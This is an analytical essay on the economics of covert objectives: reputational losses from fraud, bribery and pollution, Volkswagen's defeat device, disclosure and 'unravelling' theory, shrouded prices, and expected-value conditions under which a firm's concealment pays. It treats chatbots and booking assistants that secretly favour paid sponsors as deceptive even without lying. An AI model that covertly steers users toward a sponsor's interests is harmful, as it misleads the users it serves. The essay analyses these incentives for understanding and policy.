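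On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of services that face its strictest scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). But the duty to state main parameters was written with feeds and ranked lists in mind. It isn't obvious how it would apply to a chatbot that recommends one mattress mid-paragraph, or what that answer's "main parameters" would be.

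### Reputational loss when a firm deceives investors

Karpoff, Lee and Martin's 2008 study examined all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misrepresenting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Fines and settlements averaged only $23.5 million per company, and most paid none. But the average company lost 38% of its market value as news of the misconduct came out.

Not all of this was reputation. Some of the fall merely corrected a share price that the false accounts had pushed too high, and some reflected the fines and lawsuits that investors expected. The researchers estimated both and attributed what remained to reputation:

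reputational loss = fall in market value − correction of the inflated price − expected legal penalties

A company worth $100 million would lose $38 million on average. About $9.3 million of that would be the correction of its inflated value, $3.3 million legal penalties and $25.3 million lost reputation, which is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in expected penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

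Since the reputational loss is a remainder, it also includes anything the researchers failed to measure. For example, if investors took the fraud as a sign that the business was in worse trouble than the corrected accounts showed, that would count as lost reputation. But the loss was larger at companies that depended more on informal trust with customers and suppliers, as one would expect if the remainder is mostly reputation.

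British evidence avoids some of the difficulties because Britain's financial regulators made a single announcement that included the fine, whereas American cases unfold over many announcements. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine. A large multiple is easier to reach when fines are small, and British fines in the study period were very small compared with the later ones for rigging interest rates and currency markets.

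### When the victims are outsiders

The British reputational losses occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2011, fines for harming third parties had a weakly positive effect on share prices.

Pollution follows the same pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss. Average penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value.

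The usual explanation is that a company's reputation matters commercially only to people who trade with it. A bank that has received false accounts from a company will charge it more for its next loan, because the next accounts may be false too. A customer who has bought a misdescribed product will pay less for the company's next one. But people living downstream of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it. Its customers may disapprove of the pollution, but it gives them no reason to expect worse goods. Armour and colleagues conclude in a VoxEU column that legal penalties should be much higher for harm to third parties, because such harm brings no market penalty.

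#### Bribery as a test of the premise

Foreign bribery provides the closest thing to a direct test of the second premise. Companies hide bribes carefully, and researchers can estimate what the companies gained from the contracts that the bribes won. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *Foreign Bribery* covers all 143 American enforcement actions brought between 1978 and May 2013 against listed companies for bribing foreign officials.

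Share prices rose by 3.3% on average when a company announced a project that investigators later connected to bribes, and fell by 5.4% on average when the bribery came out. The fall was much larger for companies that also faced charges of financial fraud, which lost 33.1% of their value, including 18.8% from reputational damage. The others lost only 2.6%, with a negligible reputational loss. After paying all the penalties, the companies without fraud charges were still ahead by about 0.4% of their market value.

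The second premise was therefore false for most of these firms, even though they were caught. Bribery was even more profitable in expectation, because the researchers estimate that a company had a 6.4% chance of being caught in any year. Making the average bribe unprofitable in advance would require penalties 8.3 times as high or a 52.8% yearly chance of detection. The 6.4% figure depends on their estimate of how many companies paid bribes undetected, which nobody can check, but they report that large changes in that estimate made little difference to the profitability of bribery.

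Both groups of companies had kept a secret, but only the group that had also deceived its investors lost heavily in the market. The comparison doesn't prove that lying to investors about a bribe multiplies the loss by 13, because a company accused of financial fraud may have falsified much more than the records of its bribes.

#### Which covert objectives deceive a trading partner

On this reasoning, a covert objective should be costly to the deployer when it is aimed at customers, but not when it is aimed at a regulator or the general public. Volkswagen's software harmed the public by polluting the air, and it also deceived customers who had paid extra for a "clean" diesel. That may be why American buyers punished the company more than the pollution studies would predict, although its worldwide sales soon recovered.

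Some deceived customers, however, can do little to punish the company. People who discovered that their Vizio televisions had been tracking what they watched had already paid for the set, and might not buy another for years. The advertisers who bought the data had received what they paid for. Social networks are similar. Their revenue comes from advertisers, so deceived users can punish them only by leaving in numbers that advertisers notice. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions is more exposed, because its users can cancel within a month.

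The studies of investor fraud probably exaggerate what most covert objectives would cost. A company with a hidden ranking weight may still have reported its profits accurately, in which case investors who learn of the weight will mainly worry about whether those profits can continue now that customers know.

### Losses that spread to rivals

Exposure can also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the deception. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, compared American sales of other German carmakers with those of non-German carmakers before and after Volkswagen's admission. They estimate that American buyers valued the other German makers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and that this reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

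This very large effect depends on a model of what the companies would otherwise have sold. BMW's actual American sales fell by only about a tenth in 2016, and those of Mercedes-Benz barely changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion. They attributed most of the loss to damaged reputation and some to buyers turning away from diesel. Former Volkswagen customers who switched to the other German brands offset part of it. The loss appears in both versions, but its size remains fairly uncertain.

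Volkswagen didn't pay for these losses, so they count as part of the harm it did but not as part of the cost its managers should have weighed. They also affect whether rivals will police one another. BMW and Mercedes had a strong interest in Volkswagen not cheating, but once it had cheated, they had an equally strong interest in nobody finding out, because American buyers would hold it against German cars in general. If a German engineer at a rival firm had taken a Jetta apart in 2012 and found the switch, revealing it would have cost his own employer money.

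Toyota or Ford had less to fear from telling the regulators. So the rival most likely to expose a covert objective is one that customers don't associate with the culprit, but that rival may also know less about how the culprit works. Companies that share a reputation tend to know more about one another, and they don't always use that knowledge to compete. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, the owner of Mercedes, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The case didn't concern defeat devices, but it shows that a reward can lead a company to report rivals it had kept quiet about.

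Companies that do business under a common name can prepare for a partner's disgrace. The longer a firm has shared a reputation, the more it needs such a plan, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine. A firm can also distance itself from the culprit, as Samba TV did after Vizio's exposure. A chatbot maker would gain by exposing a competitor's secretly sponsored assistant if users took it as evidence about that company alone, but would do better to keep quiet if they took it as evidence about chatbots in general.

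## When concealment can last: the economic theory

A chatbot maker with no hidden sponsor can say that nobody pays for its recommendations and let customers draw their own conclusions about the companies that say nothing. According to a well-known argument in economics, this should be enough to make almost every company reveal its secrets.

Suppose five travel sites each run a booking assistant, and hidden commissions add $0, $5, $10, $15 and $20 to the cost of an average trip. Travellers know these five figures, but not which belongs to which site. As long as every site keeps quiet, travellers expect any of them to add $10. The site with no commissions gains by publishing proof of this. The average among the silent sites then rises to $12.50, so the $5 site does better by publishing too. That raises the average to $15, and the $10 site publishes, followed by the $15 site. Travellers can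 then infer that the only silent site is the one that adds $20.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved it with essentially the same argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, which he can withhold but not falsify. Since he could always reveal everything, he withholds data only if this leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. Buyers therefore never underestimate the product. If they sometimes overestimated it, they would be too optimistic on average. But Milgrom assumes that buyers understand how the salesman chooses what to report, so they are right on average. The salesman therefore never gains by withholding data.

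### Which premises covert objectives break

Hardly any covert objectives would last if this argument applied to them, but it depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, including that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers know the range of quality on offer, and that they correctly judge sellers who disclose nothing.

Travellers in the example knew that one site in five was costing them $20 a trip, but real customers usually don't know there is anything to disclose. People who bought a Vizio television in 2014 had no reason to wonder why the box didn't mention tracking, because few of them knew that a television could recognise what was on its screen. Milgrom acknowledges that his model relies on an extreme form of checking, in which the buyer can verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

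Silence is also less suspicious when some sellers have nothing to report. *Certification Design with Common Values* describes a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that if some sellers don't know the quality of their own goods, sellers of bad goods can hide among them. A company that builds its assistant on another firm's language model may not know whether the model favours anyone, so a company that does know can plausibly claim ignorance too. Laws that force firms to disclose whatever they find can make this worse by giving firms a reason not to look. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects.

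Disclosure also has to be cheap and verifiable. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the unravelling argument works only if fraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Trivago advertised the best price, and GM's privacy policy stated that it didn't sell driving data, so neither was silent. If dishonest firms can make the same claims as honest ones, the claims don't help customers tell them apart. An honest firm could open its code to inspectors, but this is expensive, and the inspectors would have to show that nothing is hidden anywhere in the system. Nvidia had this problem when it denied that its chips contained backdoors.

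Even when people know that a seller could have told them more, many don't infer that the seller is withholding bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Players tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Other experiments, summarised in Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should*, suggest that people may not even notice missing information unless something draws their attention to it. Someone whose phone has a covert objective gets almost no feedback, because they never find out which route or hotel an honest program would have picked.

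Honest firms may also have reasons to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two competitors both stay silent, even though disclosure is free, because customers who could compare their products properly would force prices down. They also suggest that cigarette makers didn't disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because disclosure would have reduced demand for all cigarettes.

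Unravelling can still work when the audience knows what to ask and can punish silence. When California's regulators withheld approval from Volkswagen's new cars, they treated silence as the worst possible answer, as buyers do in Milgrom's model. But they could do this only after the road tests had made them suspicious.

People can also be deceived even when they know roughly how common deception is. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. It defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another available message would have. A booking assistant that describes a sponsored flight accurately but doesn't mention the sponsor is therefore deceptive without lying. Sobel shows that deception can persist when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, even if both behave rationally. Travellers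 might know that a third of booking assistants take secret commissions and still be wrong about the one they are using.

### Why competitors may not tell

Customers who can't discover a covert objective themselves might learn about it from a competitor. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* why competitors may say nothing, even if advertising is free.

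Their example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, but end up spending $20 on these extras, which for simplicity are assumed to cost the hotel nothing. Competition drives the advertised price down to $80. A rival called Transparent then offers rooms at $100 with free extras, and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. Guests who hear the warning can avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone and taking a taxi, at an inconvenience worth $10. A night at Hilton now costs them $90 in all, which is $10 less than before and $10 less than a night at Transparent, so they stay at Hilton and Transparent gains no customers.

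Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It doesn't need every guest to be naive. A hotel can charge $20 for extras, which only unaware guests will pay, or $10, which everyone will pay because avoiding the extras costs as much. The high, hidden charge brings in more if over half the guests are unaware. In general, hiding the charge pays if

share of unaware customers > cost of avoiding the charge / highest charge the firm can make

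Customers often don't know the full cost of what they buy. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. They also cite a British survey in which about half of bank customers had no idea what their bank charged for common services.

Some covert objectives fit this model well. A traveller who asks a booking assistant for a neutral table of flights can usually avoid the sponsored flight and still use the assistant for free. A competitor that taught people to do this would make the sponsored assistant more useful to them. A Vizio owner who learned about the tracking could also turn it off and keep the television.

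Gabaix and Laibson expect customers to learn over time. They think a particular charge tends to start out hidden and expensive, then becomes cheaper and better known, while firms invent new charges and new customers arrive. Hotel guests learn about a charge when they see the bill, but a driver whom a navigation app delays by two minutes is never told, so hidden weights may not follow this pattern.

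### Sharing a hidden margin

Customers can't always avoid the hidden charge, even when they know about it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, study markets of this kind. In their model, each firm compares its share of the profits from deception with what it could earn by telling everyone the truth. It stays silent if

s × (f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

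where s is the firm's share of customers, f the visible price, a the hidden price and c the cost of serving a customer. The product is worth v to the customer, and u is what the customer would gain by not buying it. A firm that reveals the hidden prices can win the whole market, but informed customers will pay it no more than v − u in total.

Suppose a free app costs $20 per user each year to run and secretly costs each user $50, which goes to the firm. The hidden margin is $30 per user. If three firms with equal market shares offer such apps, each earns $10 averaged over all users in the market. If the app is worth $28 a year to users, a firm that revealed the hidden cost could win the whole market, charge up to $28 and earn up to $8 per user. That is less than $10, so none of the three reveals it. With five equal firms, each earns only $6, so any one of them could gain by revealing it.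 Small firms have the strongest incentive to reveal, since a firm with a tenth of the market earns only $3 by keeping quiet.

The $8 may overstate the temptation to reveal the full price. The model has only one round, so the firm that reveals gets its whole reward before its rivals respond. Once customers know the full price, competition drives profits to zero. A firm that expected its rivals to match its price within weeks might prefer to keep its $6 a year.

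#### Products that aren't worth their cost

Now suppose the app is worth only $15 to its users but still costs $20 to run. Nobody can sell it at a profit to people who know what they are paying, so a firm that reveals the hidden price destroys its own business as well as its rivals'. Even if a hundred firms shared the $30, none of them would gain by telling the truth. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that deception is most secure where the product isn't worth its cost. Informed customers don't help either, because they never buy the product and so no firm competes for them.

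A better product can even protect a worse one. If customers who learn the truth will switch to a good alternative that sells at cost, nobody profits from educating them. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to American investment funds. Most researchers think share-picking funds do worse for investors, after fees, than cheap index funds, though some dispute it. Yet the number of share-picking funds grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012. Vanguard, the index-fund specialist, has tried to educate investors for decades, but its margins are low. In 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion.

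On this theory, a rival should be more willing to reveal that a good navigation app secretly takes payments from a restaurant than to expose an app that people would abandon if they understood its hidden aim. The navigation app's customers will still want an app after they learn about the payments. However, the theory assumes that firms know what their rivals are hiding and can inform every customer at no cost, which Heidhues and colleagues call unrealistically extreme. Deception is more likely to last if revealing it is expensive or if the information reaches only some customers.

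#### Who keeps the money

Hiding a price doesn't necessarily raise a firm's profit. Hilton returned all $20 from its extras to guests through cheaper rooms. Firms can keep the hidden margin only if something limits how far they can cut the visible price. For many products that limit is about zero, because a firm that paid people to sign up would attract people who took the money and never used the product. Feeds and chatbots that are already free have reached this limit, so their owners can't easily return hidden earnings to users through a lower price. They might still spend those earnings on computing power or advertising to attract more users.

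Because of this limit, a firm may be willing to let its rivals copy a new method of deception, as *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) shows. In the market with five apps worth $28 each, a firm would earn $8 by telling the truth and only $6 by staying quiet. Suppose one firm finds a way to take another $15 a year from each user without their noticing. If all five use it, the hidden margin rises to $45 and each firm's share to $9, so none of them gains by telling the truth. If the inventor kept the method to itself, its rivals would still have a reason to reveal the deception. Imitation can therefore make the secret safer among firms that hide the same thing, even though more people know it.

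### What a single deployer should compare

Volkswagen's secret didn't depend on a share of anyone else's. A deployer acting alone has to compare the gain from concealment with the risk of exposure. As before, g is the yearly gain and h the exposure rate, and L is the loss on exposure. Another year of concealment brings in g and carries a chance h of losing L, so it pays only if

g > h × L

If g is $100 million and L is $2 billion, the two sides are equal when h is 5% a year. Over the whole life of the secret, ignoring interest, the deployer can expect to gain

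(g − h × L) / h

This comes to a gain of about $1.3 billion at an exposure rate of 3% and a loss of $1 billion at 10%. Interest would make both figures smaller but wouldn't turn a gain into a loss.

Since g counts only the revenue that depends on secrecy, it can be small. Labels barely reduced sponsored choices in the book experiment, so a shop with similar customers would have little reason to take the risk. The best estimates of h, about 6% a year for foreign bribery and 18% for false accounts, are both above 5%, so a deployer that faced either rate would lose on average in this example. But neither estimate is for hidden code, and a deployer that could lose only five times its yearly gain would profit at any rate below 20%.

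#### A loss that grows

L usually grows over time, because each year of sales adds cars to recall and customers to compensate. Suppose the loss starts at $500 million and grows by $300 million a year, with a yearly gain of $100 million and an exposure rate of 5%. Concealment pays for the first five years, until the loss reaches $2 billion. A deployer that could stop at that point and remove every trace would profit most by doing so.

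Many deployers can't remove the evidence of what they have already done. Volkswagen could have stopped installing its software in 2012, but hundreds of thousands of cars would still have contained it. If stopping doesn't change the chance of exposure, another year adds $100 million to the deployer's gain and $300 million to what it owes if caught. Continuing is then profitable on average if the deployer thinks the chance of ever being caught is below a third.

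A deployer can be right to continue a deception even if it should not have started it. With the earlier constant loss of $2 billion and exposure rate of 10%, concealment loses $1 billion on average, so nobody should start. But a deployer that has already started would lose the full $2 billion by confessing today, whereas by continuing it can expect to collect another $1 billion before it has to pay. Confession is better only if it cuts the bill by more than half, or if the bill is growing fast. Volkswagen's supervisors were in this position in 2012, when they chose to keep concealing the software. Leniency can change the calculation, as it did for Daimler in the diesel cartel.

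A deployer also can't lose more than it is worth. A start-up worth $50 million can't pay $2 billion. If a hidden sponsor brings it $5 million a year, concealment is profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 10% a year, however much harm it does.

### The manager and the firm

The condition treats the deployer as one person who collects the gains and bears the losses. In a company, these are often different people. At an exposure rate of 10% a year, a manager who leaves after three years faces a 27% chance of exposure while in post (1 − 0.9³). In the other 73% of cases, any later exposure falls on a successor.

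A short stay makes concealment more attractive to a manager only when the loss from exposure grows over time, because a manager who leaves early also gives up the later gains. Suppose the deployer whose loss starts at $500 million and rises by $300 million a year instead had a 10% chance of exposure each year. A manager who stayed three years, and was credited with every gain and charged for every loss in that time, could expect about $271 million in gains and $211 million in losses. If the company continued until someone exposed it, it could expect $1 billion in gains and $3.2 billion in losses.

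No real manager faces losses of that size personally. Suppose a manager earns an extra $1 million a year from the scheme and would lose $5 million in future earnings if it came out. With a 10% chance of exposure each year, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the manager profits from a scheme that could be ruining the company. The threat of prison changes this calculation, but the jail sentences that American and German courts gave Volkswagen employees are exceptions among the cases here.

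#### Taking back pay

Companies can narrow the gap by reclaiming bonuses (clawback). If a company could reclaim the manager's bonus for seven years after the manager left, the chance of exposure in time would rise from 27% to 65%. But a manager who has to return a bonus is no worse off than an honest manager. With a 35% chance of keeping the money, concealment is still worth trying unless there is a further penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a career.

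Clawback rules may also miss covert objectives. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges that correct false accounts have had to reclaim some of the bonuses their executives received in the previous three years. A company that secretly sells its customers' data can report the income accurately. When the sales are discovered, it has no accounts to correct, so this rule doesn't apply.

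The gap is smaller for founders who keep a large stake in their company for decades, since much of the loss falls on their own shares. These founders can also be harder to remove. Owners who plan to sell have the opposite incentive, because a buyer who doesn't know the secret will pay for the profits it brings in.

#### Heads of state

If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, a president who serves one four-year term has a 34% chance of being exposed in office. Voters can't reclaim anything afterwards, and much of the cost may fall on others, such as exporters whose foreign customers stop trusting them. A president can also make exposure less likely by classifying documents, and reduce the personal loss by influencing who investigates.

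A ruler who expects to stay in power for thirty years is more likely to be in office when the secret comes out. But that ruler probably controls the courts and newspapers, which makes exposure at home less likely and less damaging. Foreign governments and companies can still retaliate.

New leaders also inherit secrets. A leader who finds that an earlier government put a backdoor in exported equipment would take the blame immediately for admitting it, but could keep collecting intelligence by staying quiet. A third option is to withdraw from the operation without revealing it, as Germany did when it sold its half of Crypto AG.

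### When concealment should last

These arguments suggest seven conditions that help a covert objective survive. For each condition, the table gives one case that met it and one that didn't. Some of the matches are rough, and what Newag's trains contained is still disputed.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The people deceived don't know what to ask, or can't check the answer | Governments that bought weakened cipher machines | Volkswagen's American regulators, once they had the road tests |
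| The system's results look normal | Trivago's highlighted offers | The lock alleged in Newag's trains |
| Those who know have little to gain by telling | Swiss intelligence, which used Crypto AG's weaknesses itself | The repair company SPS, which stood to lose its contract |
| Customers wouldn't move to a rival that revealed the secret | Hotels with hidden charges, in Gabaix and Laibson's example | Five equal firms with a good product, in the model by Heidhues and colleagues |
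| The gain exceeds the expected loss | Most companies caught bribing foreign officials without financial fraud | GM's sales of driving data, given the penalties it faced |
| The people who decide don't pay for exposure | Trivago's managers | The Volkswagen managers who went to prison |
| The deployer needs the secret only for a short time | Uber, if Greyball gave it time to become popular | Volkswagen, which needed new approvals every year |

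A deployer doesn't need to meet all of these conditions. A very low exposure rate can make up for a huge possible loss, and a manager who will never suffer the consequences of exposure has little reason to care about either. But some of the conditions conflict. Having few insiders makes a leak less likely, but leaves fewer people who can repair the system or notice that someone else has taken control of it.

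### Whether deployers really calculate

No known document shows a manager multiplying h by L, and the calculation would be hard to do because estimates of h differ so much. With a gain of $100 million and a loss of $2 billion, an error of a few percentage points in the exposure rate is enough to turn an expected profit into an expected loss.

Organisations also drift into concealment. An engineer adds a rule to solve a problem, a supervisor approves it without asking many questions, and a few years later somebody has to explain it to a regulator. At each step, people decide only whether to go a little further. A firm may keep a profitable bug without ever formally deciding to.

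Other deployers aren't trying to make money. Someone who wants to influence politics may accept a commercial loss. Some deployers also have scruples, which were part of the reason Germany left Crypto AG.

Gabaix and Laibson mention a rival explanation for expensive add-ons. Ayres and Nalebuff suggest that firms, like their customers, are partly being short-sighted, and would earn more by keeping add-on prices low and building a good reputation. If that's right, customers' ignorance explains how firms can hide prices, but not why they choose to.

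A defender of the theory could answer that it doesn't require firms to calculate. Firms that conceal successfully will grow, and others will copy what they can see of their methods, even if no one understands why those methods are profitable. This argument is most plausible for hidden fees, where thousands of firms try slightly different contracts every year. It is much less plausible for rare decisions with an enormous possible loss, such as installing a defeat device or a national backdoor, because nobody makes enough of them to learn from the results.

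Mistakes about the exposure rate are also unlikely to cancel out. Milgrom's paper discusses the "winner's curse" in auctions for oil rights, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the oil. Something similar should happen with secrets. If ten managers have the same opportunity to deceive customers and each estimates the chance of getting caught, those who go ahead will mostly be the ones who underestimated it. Concealment can then be a bad bet for most who try it, even if managers judge the risk correctly on average.
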